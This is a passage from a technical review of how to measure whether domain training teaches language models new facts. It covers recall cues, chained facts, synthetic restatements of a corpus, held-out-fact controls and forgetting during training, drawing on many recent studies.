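A model may complete a passage correctly without having stored the fact. The passages average 116 words, and a description of a Manchester club in the early 1990s narrows down which band might have played there first. The researchers tried to remove guessable facts and turned reasoning off for this part of the test. The smallest model, with one billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, so the passages did not simply give the answers away. But a stronger model is also better at guessing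 from context. Testing models on passages about events after their training would show how much of the 95 to 98% comes from inference.

### What reasoning recovers

Reasoning before answering let models designed for it recover 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not directly know, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. None of the questions needs several steps, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find a stored answer. They also argue that luck does not explain the improvement, because reasoning made the answers to a given question more consistent.

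Inference could still account for some of the recovery. A model that has encoded one fact about a band has probably encoded others, and can use them to work out the answer. The researchers acknowledge this but consider retrieval the simpler explanation. Retrieval probably accounts for more of the recovery than inference does, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

A prompting test that requires an immediate answer can therefore miss part of a real gain from domain training. Suppose training adds 10 percentage points to the share of a field's facts that a model stores, and the model recalls them as well as Gemini 3 Pro recalls rare facts. Its score would rise by 6.3 points without reasoning and by about 8.3 with it. A smaller model's score might well rise less.

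Testing only with reasoning can also mislead, because training on short answers can make a model write much less before it answers, as Shi and colleagues found. Such a model would lose this aid to recall as well as its skill at mathematics. Running both the base and adapted models with and without reasoning would help separate changes in what the model has stored from changes in how much it reasons.

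### Supplying the first piece of the answer

Another way to find out whether a model has stored a fact it gets wrong is to give it the start of the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 open models, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three sets of closed-book questions in English. They put the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Their main results exclude single-token answers, because the first token would be the whole answer.

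The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In all but the three weakest models, the share was between 40 and 50%, and it did not fall as models got larger. A random first token lowered accuracy, so forcing the model to start an answer is not enough by itself.

The cue may give away information. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris if told that it starts with P. Sok and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways.

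First, they let the models reason without the cue and took 16 samples per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one sample was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. The cue had corrected about 46% of the errors, so the rate for the rest must be about 44%. The cue therefore tends to work on facts that the model can also recall without it, although one right answer in 16 could sometimes be a lucky guess.

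Second, they paired questions that had the same type of answer and tested each question with two cues, the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. They compared pairs in which the model had originally considered the two tokens about equally likely. Four models usually changed their answer under either cue, but they continued the correct start with more confidence in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This preference is real but modest, and much of the 40 to 50% may still come from information in the cue.

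This method can overstate how many facts a model learned from domain training. An adapted model that has only learned to spell drug names will complete "Ida" as "idarucizumab" more often than the base model, whatever the question. To check for this, a tester could give the same cue with questions about other drugs and see whether the adapted model still writes "idarucizumab".

### Facts that a model can state but not combine

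Some questions can only be answered by using one stored fact to reach another. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, studied why models fail at such questions after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer no more than about 6% of the questions. In one example, the models were trained on the facts that a protein called IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

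After fine-tuning, the models recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5 to 18% of the questions that chained two together. To find out why, the researchers copied the hidden state for the entity in the question from one layer into an earlier or later layer of the same model, then let the computation continue. This adds no new information about the fact, so any improvement must come from moving information the model already has.

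For Qwen2.5-7B on the biomedical questions, the results were:

| Method | Chained questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% |
| Copying a hidden state from an unrelated fact | 19.4% |
| Reasoning in words before answering | 39.0% |
| Copying the model's own hidden state to the best layer | 50.4% |

Copying from early or late layers into the middle ones helped most. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores a new fact in layers where it supports direct recall, but that the fact doesn't reach the computation in the middle layers that combines facts. Once the model can recite the fact, the loss is close to zero, so further training barely changes the weights.

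The 50.4% is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the layers that worked best for the answer they were looking for. Their second experiment doesn't have this weakness. They added a term to the loss that pulls the entity's hidden state in a middle layer, *h*(middle), towards its state in a later layer, *h*(late):

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × ‖*h*(middle) − *h*(late)‖² / ‖*h*(late)‖²

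With λ, the strength of the pull, set to 1, accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models, with no loss of direct recall. Applying the same term between two late layers had little or no effect. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that where a model stores a fact limits its use. But the models learned from questions and answers rather than raw text, and the tests required combining facts rather than answering in new words, so the same mechanism may not explain the failures with the biographies.

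### Restating a corpus in several forms

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained repeatedly on one sentence were less accurate at applying the fact, or combining it with others, than models trained on restatements and questions. Varied recall and paraphrase prompts helped even when the training text contained no worked applications. If varied text makes facts easier to use, a developer can ask a language model to restate the domain corpus before training on it.

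Lee and colleagues distinguish paraphrases from what they call auxiliary views, which explain the same material in another genre. They took 36 recent documents (computer science papers, US appeal court opinions and medical case reports) and used a language model to rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum questions with answers. They compared training texts of equal length, so including the blog posts meant repeating the original less often. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 100 training steps under conditions close to its original pre-training.

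| Training text | Log-probability of the exact phrase | Multiple choice: stated facts | Multiple choice: inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.3 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents | −10.0 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | −10.3 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.6 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −12.0 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that was never trained on the original documents gave the best answers about them, even on facts that the originals state directly. It was also the worst of the four trained models at completing phrases from the documents, assigning them on average about one-seventh the probability that the model trained on the originals did. A developer who measured only phrase completion would have picked the wrong training set.

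The inference column is based on 322 questions, so its differences are less certain than those for stated facts, which are based on 4,515. The benefit was small or absent in a one-billion-parameter model and grew with model size. It did not depend on a strong generator. Lee and colleagues tried eleven generator settings, and all beat paraphrasing by about 1 to 3 points. The best generator was a 20-billion-parameter model that scored lowest on knowledge of the documents' subjects among the generators they measured.

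Training on far more text can produce much larger gains. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use seven fixed prompts to turn a passage into key concepts, a mind map, implications, difficult questions with answers, case studies, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation. They repeat the prompts until the new text is hundreds or thousands of times as long as the original, then train a model on it and ask closed-book questions about the original passages.

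| Test and model | Synthetic tokens | Before training | Questions and answers only | All seven forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: 200 Wikipedia passages, Qwen2.5-7B | 120 million | 31.3% | 89.6% | 91.3% |
| QuALITY: 265 long passages, Llama 3 8B | 455 million | 39.3% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| MultiHop-RAG: 609 articles, Qwen2.5-7B | 15 million | 60.9% | not tested | 86.6% |
| MultiHop-RAG: 609 articles, Llama 3 8B | 15 million | 73.2% | not tested | 88.4% |

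On SQuAD, the trained model did as well without the passages as the original model did with the passages in its prompt (91.4%). This is strong evidence that training on text can make facts accessible. The MultiHop-RAG scores are harder to interpret, because models not trained on the articles got 61 to 73% right. Many of the answers must have been easy to guess or already known, and some of the gain may come from practice with questions. Training another copy on restatements of different articles would show how much of the gain comes from practice.

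The method takes a lot of compute because it greatly expands the text. It expanded the SQuAD text by a factor of about 4,000 and the QuALITY text by about 350. At the QuALITY ratio, the 18 million tokens of Hitachi manuals would become 6.3 billion.

### Does paraphrasing help?

The findings on plain paraphrasing conflict. It produced large gains in the biography experiment, especially when combined with shuffling. On SQuAD, Tang and colleagues reached 86.9% with rephrased passages alone, gaining 93% of the improvement they got from all seven forms. In the experiment with OLMo 2, nine paraphrases did no better than repeating the original. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues in which paraphrasing made factual learning worse.

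Lee and colleagues propose that batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each weight update, explains the disagreement. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained models on six documents with different batch sizes, filling the rest of each batch with general text. With 64 sequences per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 repetitions of the original documents, then got sharply worse as it overfitted. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 repetitions. With 256 sequences per batch, repeating the originals worked nearly as well as using paraphrases on inferences and slightly better on stated facts. The extra general text seems to prevent the same overfitting that paraphrases prevent, so using both adds little.

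This probably explains part of the conflict, but the experiments differ in more than batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch on text that gave facts in a fixed order, and much of their gain came from changing that order. Paraphrasing a journal article sentence by sentence would keep its order. Tang and colleagues used thousands of times more text than their source contained, far more than nine paraphrases would provide. A developer with a small corpus and small batches has the most to gain from paraphrasing, and should vary the order of the facts as well as the wording.

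## Tests with facts the model had not seen before

With a public benchmark, the tester rarely knows whether the base model already had the answer or whether the domain corpus contained it. Testers can avoid both problems by using facts that the corpus is known to contain and that the base model can't have read. If the score on these facts rises, the domain training must be responsible, either because the model learned the facts from the text or because it got better at answering that kind of question. Held-out facts, the control used earlier with fine-tuning, help to distinguish these two explanations.

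### Private, recent and invented facts

Private documents are the most realistic source of unseen facts, because companies want to know whether training will teach a model what is in their own manuals. The tester has to check that the documents are private. The manuals that Tsunokake and colleagues used describe a commercial product, and Hitachi publishes them on its website, so the base model's training data may have included some of them. Testing the base model on the same questions before training shows how many it can already answer.

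Articles written after a model's training data ends are easy to find, but they repeat many old facts, and some of their new facts are predictable. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) shows how careful the checks need to be. It uses 291 dated facts from eight areas, including drug approvals, lottery draws and rocket launches. Each area also has questions the model should be able to answer, because a score of zero could mean only that the prompt doesn't work. The study records the score that guessing would get, and its search of the training text found 52 sentences that begin with the exact words of a test prompt. With those sentences left in, the model could have passed by completing a string of words.

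A model's loss can help confirm that an article is new to it. Choi (2026), in *Autolearn*, measured an average loss of 1.25 on 20 passages of familiar science and about 2.2 on 20 passages about discoveries made after the model's training. But 20 plausible false passages had almost the same loss as the discoveries, so a high loss shows only that the content is unfamiliar.

Another option is to test a model whose pre-training text predates the facts. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model pre-trained only on English text published before 1931, and tests it on 1,000 later facts, 100 from each decade. The study uses an instruction-tuned version, so the tester would still have to check that the instruction-tuning data did not contain modern facts.

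Invented facts are certain to be new, and the tester can decide how often each appears and in what words. But a language model usually writes them, and its inventions tend to resemble one another. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, had GPT-4o write news stories, blog posts and other documents about invented events, along with questions. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question without the document, and the researchers scored only the questions it failed. Some of these were still easy in multiple-choice form. One asked who had left instructions for building a steeple, and only one of the four options was a person's name.

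### Subtracting the change on held-out facts

The earlier design for splitting fine-tuning questions by fact relied on a subtraction that also separates the two explanations here:

stored-fact effect = (change on facts in the corpus) − (change on held-out facts)

Here it is with invented numbers:

| Facts | Base model | Adapted model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
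| Held-out | 20% | 26% | 6 points |

The model gained 18 − 6 = 12 points from reading the facts. The other 6 points came from format, which here includes better guessing and familiarity with the field's vocabulary.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used it to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict that passage. The paper states two assumptions, which also apply here.

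(a) Parallel trends means that the scores on both sets would have changed by the same amount if the corpus had contained none of the tested facts. Assigning facts to the two sets at random makes this likely, but taking the corpus facts from headlines and the held-out facts from footnotes does not. Equal starting scores are not enough either, because a model can be closer to knowing some facts than others. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on the codes of biomedical terms and found that it learned codes faster and more completely when it already had some hidden knowledge of them.

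(b) No anticipation means that training on a fact has no effect before the training takes place, so the "before" score must come from a model that has not yet read the fact. If the base model had already read the corpus, the 12 points would measure only the effect of reading it again.

The corpus must also contain no clues to the held-out facts. If it names the maker of one drug, the model may infer the answer to a held-out question about who makes a closely related drug. The subtraction would then remove part of the knowledge the tester wants to measure.

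Finally, 12 points does not mean that the model stored 12% of the facts. The earlier correction for guessing applies here too, with the held-out score of 26% in place of the chance score. If the model newly stored a share *s* of the corpus facts and can state all of them, then

0.38 = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.26

which gives *s* = 0.16. The share is larger than 12% because the model would have answered some of the newly stored facts correctly anyway. Even this figure leaves out facts that the model stored but can't produce in response to the test's questions.

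With random assignment, one could skip the "before" scores and subtract 26 from 38. Lesci and colleagues show that this simpler estimate is also unbiased, but it is usually noisier.

### Scores also rise on facts the model never read

Testing on held-out facts matters because scores on them can rise nearly as much as scores on facts in the training text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on a mix of 5% documents about invented events and 95% ordinary web text, leaving a third of the events out entirely. Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose on both sets of events, and only slightly more on those in the training text.

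Training on the web text alone did not raise accuracy, so without the held-out events, the whole rise would have looked like learned facts. The researchers conclude that they can't cleanly separate learning the facts from learning what the invented documents have in common. They suspect that the events overlap more than intended.

*Writability and the Pathway* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how this happens. The researchers attached trainable lookup tables to GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and left its original weights unchanged. They trained the tables on 50 invented facts, each in one sentence, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380". They left another 50 facts, about different subjects, out of the training.

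The trained model completed all 50 written sentences correctly. It also completed 29.3% of the unwritten ones when the researchers trained only the tables' rows, and 18.7% when they also trained weights that all the rows share. Before training, it had completed none.

The training text did not state any of the 50 unwritten facts, but for 35 of them, the correct answer was also the answer to a written fact. Ignoring the subject and always giving the most common answer among written facts of the same type would score 26% on the unwritten facts, close to the model's 29.3%.

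The same program would score 38% on the written facts. Guessing common answers therefore helps more on the written set, so subtracting the unwritten score would not remove all of its effect. A tester can avoid this by giving both sets the same mix of answers. If the two sets shared no answers, the problem would be worse, because guessing common answers would then help only on the written facts.

Gao and colleagues also asked about the facts in question form, which the training had not included. No reply matched the expected answer exactly, but exact matching was a nearly useless measure here. When the researchers put the correct fact in the prompt of the original GPT-2, 49 of its 50 replies contained the answer, but only 2 matched it exactly.

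In the version that did best on the questions, 28.7% of replies about written facts contained the correct answer, compared with 7.3% for unwritten facts. This difference of about 21 points suggests that the model could use some of the facts in a new form. But 31.3% of replies about unwritten facts contained an answer that belonged to a different, written fact. Gao and colleagues warn against subtracting the 31.3% from the 28.7%, because one counts intrusions and the other counts correct answers, and a single reply can contain both. Because the study used 50 facts per set and a method quite unlike DAPT, it is more useful as an example of good controls than as evidence about domain training.

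### Recent news as a test

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and the average macro-F1 score rose by 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers then wrote questions from pages published after the last of the new training data. Five of the six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028. Öncel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models gained knowledge and did not just memorise pages. But the training text could not have reported those events, so most of this gain must come from something else. Some of the gain could come from useful background knowledge, since a model that knows who took office last year can make better guesses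 about this year's news. The rest probably comes from handling the questions better.

The published results by question type allow a rough version of the subtraction, with questions about older news as the control. These are the average changes in accuracy across the six models, in percentage points.

| Question type | Older news | Later news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | +5.4 | +4.6 | −0.8 |
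| Multiple choice | +0.5 | +4.1 | +3.6 |

The gain on true-or-false questions was about as large for news that predated the new training data, so it is poor evidence that the model learned new facts. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence. The older news is an imperfect control because more than half of the pages in each collection came from addresses that had been visited before, and many of these pages would have restated older facts. The true effect of the new text could therefore be larger than the differences in the table.

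### The arms of a full test

Held-out facts show how much of a gain came from something other than reading the answers, but they don't show what caused it. To identify the cause, the tester has to train more copies of the base model, each on different text, as separate arms of the experiment.

One copy trains on text in the same style without the tested facts, such as abstracts about other drugs. Another trains only on general instructions, which accounted for most of the improvement in finance and law in the 2023 experiment. Combining the two kinds of training shows whether they help each other. Here are invented scores on the facts in the corpus, continuing the earlier example:

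| Domain text | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 29% |
| Same style, without the facts | 26% | 33% |
| Same style, with the facts | 38% | 53% |

A developer who compared only the finished model with the base model would report a gain of 33 points. The facts account for 20 of those points (53 − 33). Instructions alone account for 9, and the style of the text accounts for the other 4.

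Without instructions, the facts added only 12 points (38 − 26). The model read the same facts in both cases, so the instructions must have helped it store them or use them in its answers. A test without the combined arms would underestimate what the domain text can contribute.

All the arms with domain text should train on the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the amount of training.

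With invented facts, there is an economical way to build the arm without the facts. The tester divides the facts at random into halves A and B, writes documents of the same kind about each, and trains one copy of the model on A and another on B. Each copy then serves as the control for the other:

effect = ½ × [(copy A − copy B on facts A) + (copy B − copy A on facts B)]

If the questions about A happen to be easier, they are easier for both copies, so the difference in difficulty cancels out.

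### Gains and losses after each reading

The result also depends on when the model is tested. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked models' knowledge of invented facts step by step during training. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, resumed the original pre-training, and inserted short passages on subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical words, 100 steps apart, some appeared ten times in different words, and some appeared only once.

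After each training step, the researchers measured the log-probability of a phrase in the original sentence, in a paraphrase of it, and in a new sentence that required combining several parts of the passage. All three log-probabilities rose soon after the model trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on other text. The phrase gained most in the original sentence and least in the new one. The timing is strong evidence that the passages caused the gains, although some of the rise may come from what the invented passages had in common.

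To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated

share of gain retained = (current log-probability − starting log-probability) / (peak log-probability − starting log-probability)

where the peak is the one that follows the last reading. This share fell by about the same amount each time the number of steps since the peak doubled. A model therefore loses as much of its gain between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 100 and 200.

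Repeating identical text produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but the model forgot faster. By the end of the measurements, 2,000 steps after the first reading, the gains were similar. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made each reading more effective but sped up forgetting. The larger model gained more per reading than the smaller one, but having already trained on more text did not increase the gain.

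Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns to state a fact that recurs too rarely, because it loses each gain before the next one. They estimated the longest interval that still allows learning by extending their forgetting curves, so its exact length is uncertain. Still, the finding matters for DAPT, in which many facts appear only once. A test of facts from the last few documents, which the model may not have forgotten yet, could make the training look more effective than it was.

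*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) later used this pattern to control learning. It inserted invented facts into the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter model and adjusted the number of paraphrases based on a probe run during training. The final model had learned the facts, though the probe's readings were very noisy.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied a case closer to DAPT. They trained three instruction-tuned models on current versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages and asked them questions after every pass. At least one of the models had already read older versions of most of these pages. Perplexity kept falling, but recall rose and fell. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, recall peaked after two passes.

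Forgetting may not explain all of the decline. The researchers gave the model no solved examples with the questions, and they scored each reply by its word overlap with the correct answer. Training an assistant on raw text can damage its replies, which would lower this score even if the model still knew the facts.

Mousavi and colleagues also report that the models learned little about rarely mentioned people and places. This finding depends on their cutoff, because they counted a subject as learned only if the model scored at least 60% on it. At each model's best point, average scores had risen by 9, 3 and 11 points for rare subjects and by 7, 3 and 12 points for common ones. Scores for rare subjects started lower, so fewer of them reached 60%.

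### Finding the failed step with Hitachi's manuals

A model can learn new facts and still fail at a task that requires them. Tsunokake and colleagues demonstrated this in a February 2026 study that trained Qwen2.5-72B on 193 documents about JP1, Hitachi's software for managing computer systems. To find out whether the model failed at recalling the facts, reasoning from them or writing a full reply, they gave it the correct results of the earlier steps.

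| Added to the customer's question | Steps left for the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Recall, reason, compose |
| Relevant passages from the manuals | Reason, compose |
| The correct conclusions | Compose |

With an expert's help, the researchers listed what a correct answer to each of the ten customer questions must contain. Each model answered every question ten times, and another copy of Qwen2.5-72B checked the replies against the lists.

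The adapted model succeeded in only 39% of attempts, about as often as the base model did with the passages in its prompt. The base model did worse without them, so three training passes over the manuals had removed a recall problem. Giving the adapted model the conclusions raised its score considerably, but not to 100%, so it had trouble with both reasoning and composing. GPT-4o succeeded more than 90% of the time when given the conclusions, which suggests that a stronger base model would solve much of the composing problem.

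The sample is very small. There were 100 attempts, but repeating a question ten times is not the same as asking ten questions. In the extreme case in which the model always succeeds on some questions and always fails on the rest, the standard error is

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 10) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points

The true success rate on questions like these could plausibly be between about 10% and 70%. The adapted model also matches the assisted base model only approximately, so it may still miss some facts.

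In an early check, the automatic grades matched an expert's on 97 of 100 answers, but the grading tested for required information and did not penalise false statements. When experts rated one adapted-model answer to each of the ten questions, they judged four useless and six useful despite containing misinformation. On a larger set of 20 questions, they rated 10 of the adapted model's answers at least useful, compared with 7 for the base model, 7 for the base model with document retrieval, and 8 for GPT-4o. They found none good enough to send unchanged.

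A separate recall test used 42 closed-book questions about the facts needed for the customer replies. Recall and perplexity both improved with more passes over the manuals, even though the amount of question-and-answer training stayed the same. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned something from the manuals themselves.

Reducing the question-and-answer training improved perplexity but slightly lowered recall. Each of the 42 questions is worth 2.4 points, so the drop may be only a question or two. The reduction also worsened the model's replies when it received the correct conclusions. Removing the general Japanese text similarly worsened replies, though it slightly improved the model's predictions of the manual passages.

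The study has no held-out facts. Some of the improvement on the 42 questions could come from familiarity with JP1's terms, or from practice at giving short answers in the product's vocabulary. Questions about a random set of manual sections left out of training would have shown how much of the improvement did.

### Recall, combination and inference

Two benchmarks from August 2026 apply a similar division to larger sets of new facts. Hou, An and colleagues (*From Memorization to Absorption*, 2026) built one of them, BLANK, from 776 documents whose contents were new to Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Some are Wikipedia-style pages created after the model's training data ends, and others are older passages for which the model could not answer any of a set of questions.

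COUNTER has 252 documents that contradict what Qwen3-4B had already learned. To make them, the researchers had the model write an encyclopedia page from memory, then had a Gemini model replace the names, dates and numbers with consistent alternatives. In one document, the game *Resident Evil Village* comes out in 2034 instead of 2021.

Both benchmarks have three types of question. Suppose a document describes a Canadian marine biologist, born in 1962, who became director of an institute in 2008. A recall question asks for her nationality. A combination question asks for both her nationality and her profession. An inference question asks how old she was when she became director, which the document does not state.

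Hou and colleagues compared several ways to train Qwen3-4B on the documents. The strongest earlier method on BLANK, Self-Tuning, trains on the text along with exercises that the model generates from it. Their method, GRIN, starts with questions and answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times and gets a reward for correct answers. Because the model would rarely produce a new fact by chance, the program adds the correct answer to its attempts.

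| Qwen3-4B on BLANK | Recall | Combination | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, without the document | 11.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Before training, with the document | 76.5% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| After Self-Tuning, without the document | 54.5% | 11.4% | 7.1% |
| After GRIN, without the document | 52.5% | 21.2% | 31.7% |

The two methods would have ranked about equal on a test of recall alone. In the second row, the model answered only about a third of the questions in the other columns even when given the document, which helps to interpret the low scores there. As a share of the second row's scores, Self-Tuning reached 71% on recall but only 19% on inference, while GRIN reached 69% on recall and 87% on inference.

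COUNTER also tests whether the model still gives the old facts after training. For each recall question, the researchers sampled five answers and counted a failure if any contained the old fact. The failure rate was 90% before training, 38% after Self-Tuning and 24% after GRIN. Sampling only one answer per question would have made the old facts look more fully replaced than they were.

BLANK's facts are new only to the model that Hou and colleagues used to select them. Without the documents, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 25% of the recall questions and 34% of the inference questions. To test another model, researchers have to filter the questions again.

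The comparison also lacks questions about documents that the model never trained on. GRIN gives the model a lot of practice at recalling facts and reasoning before it answers, which could raise its inference score even on unfamiliar documents. Since Qwen3-4B started near zero on inference, most of the rise probably depends on facts from the text. But GRIN's advantage over Self-Tuning could come from storing the facts in a more usable form or from reasoning better with the same facts. Testing both trained models on held-out documents supplied in the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.
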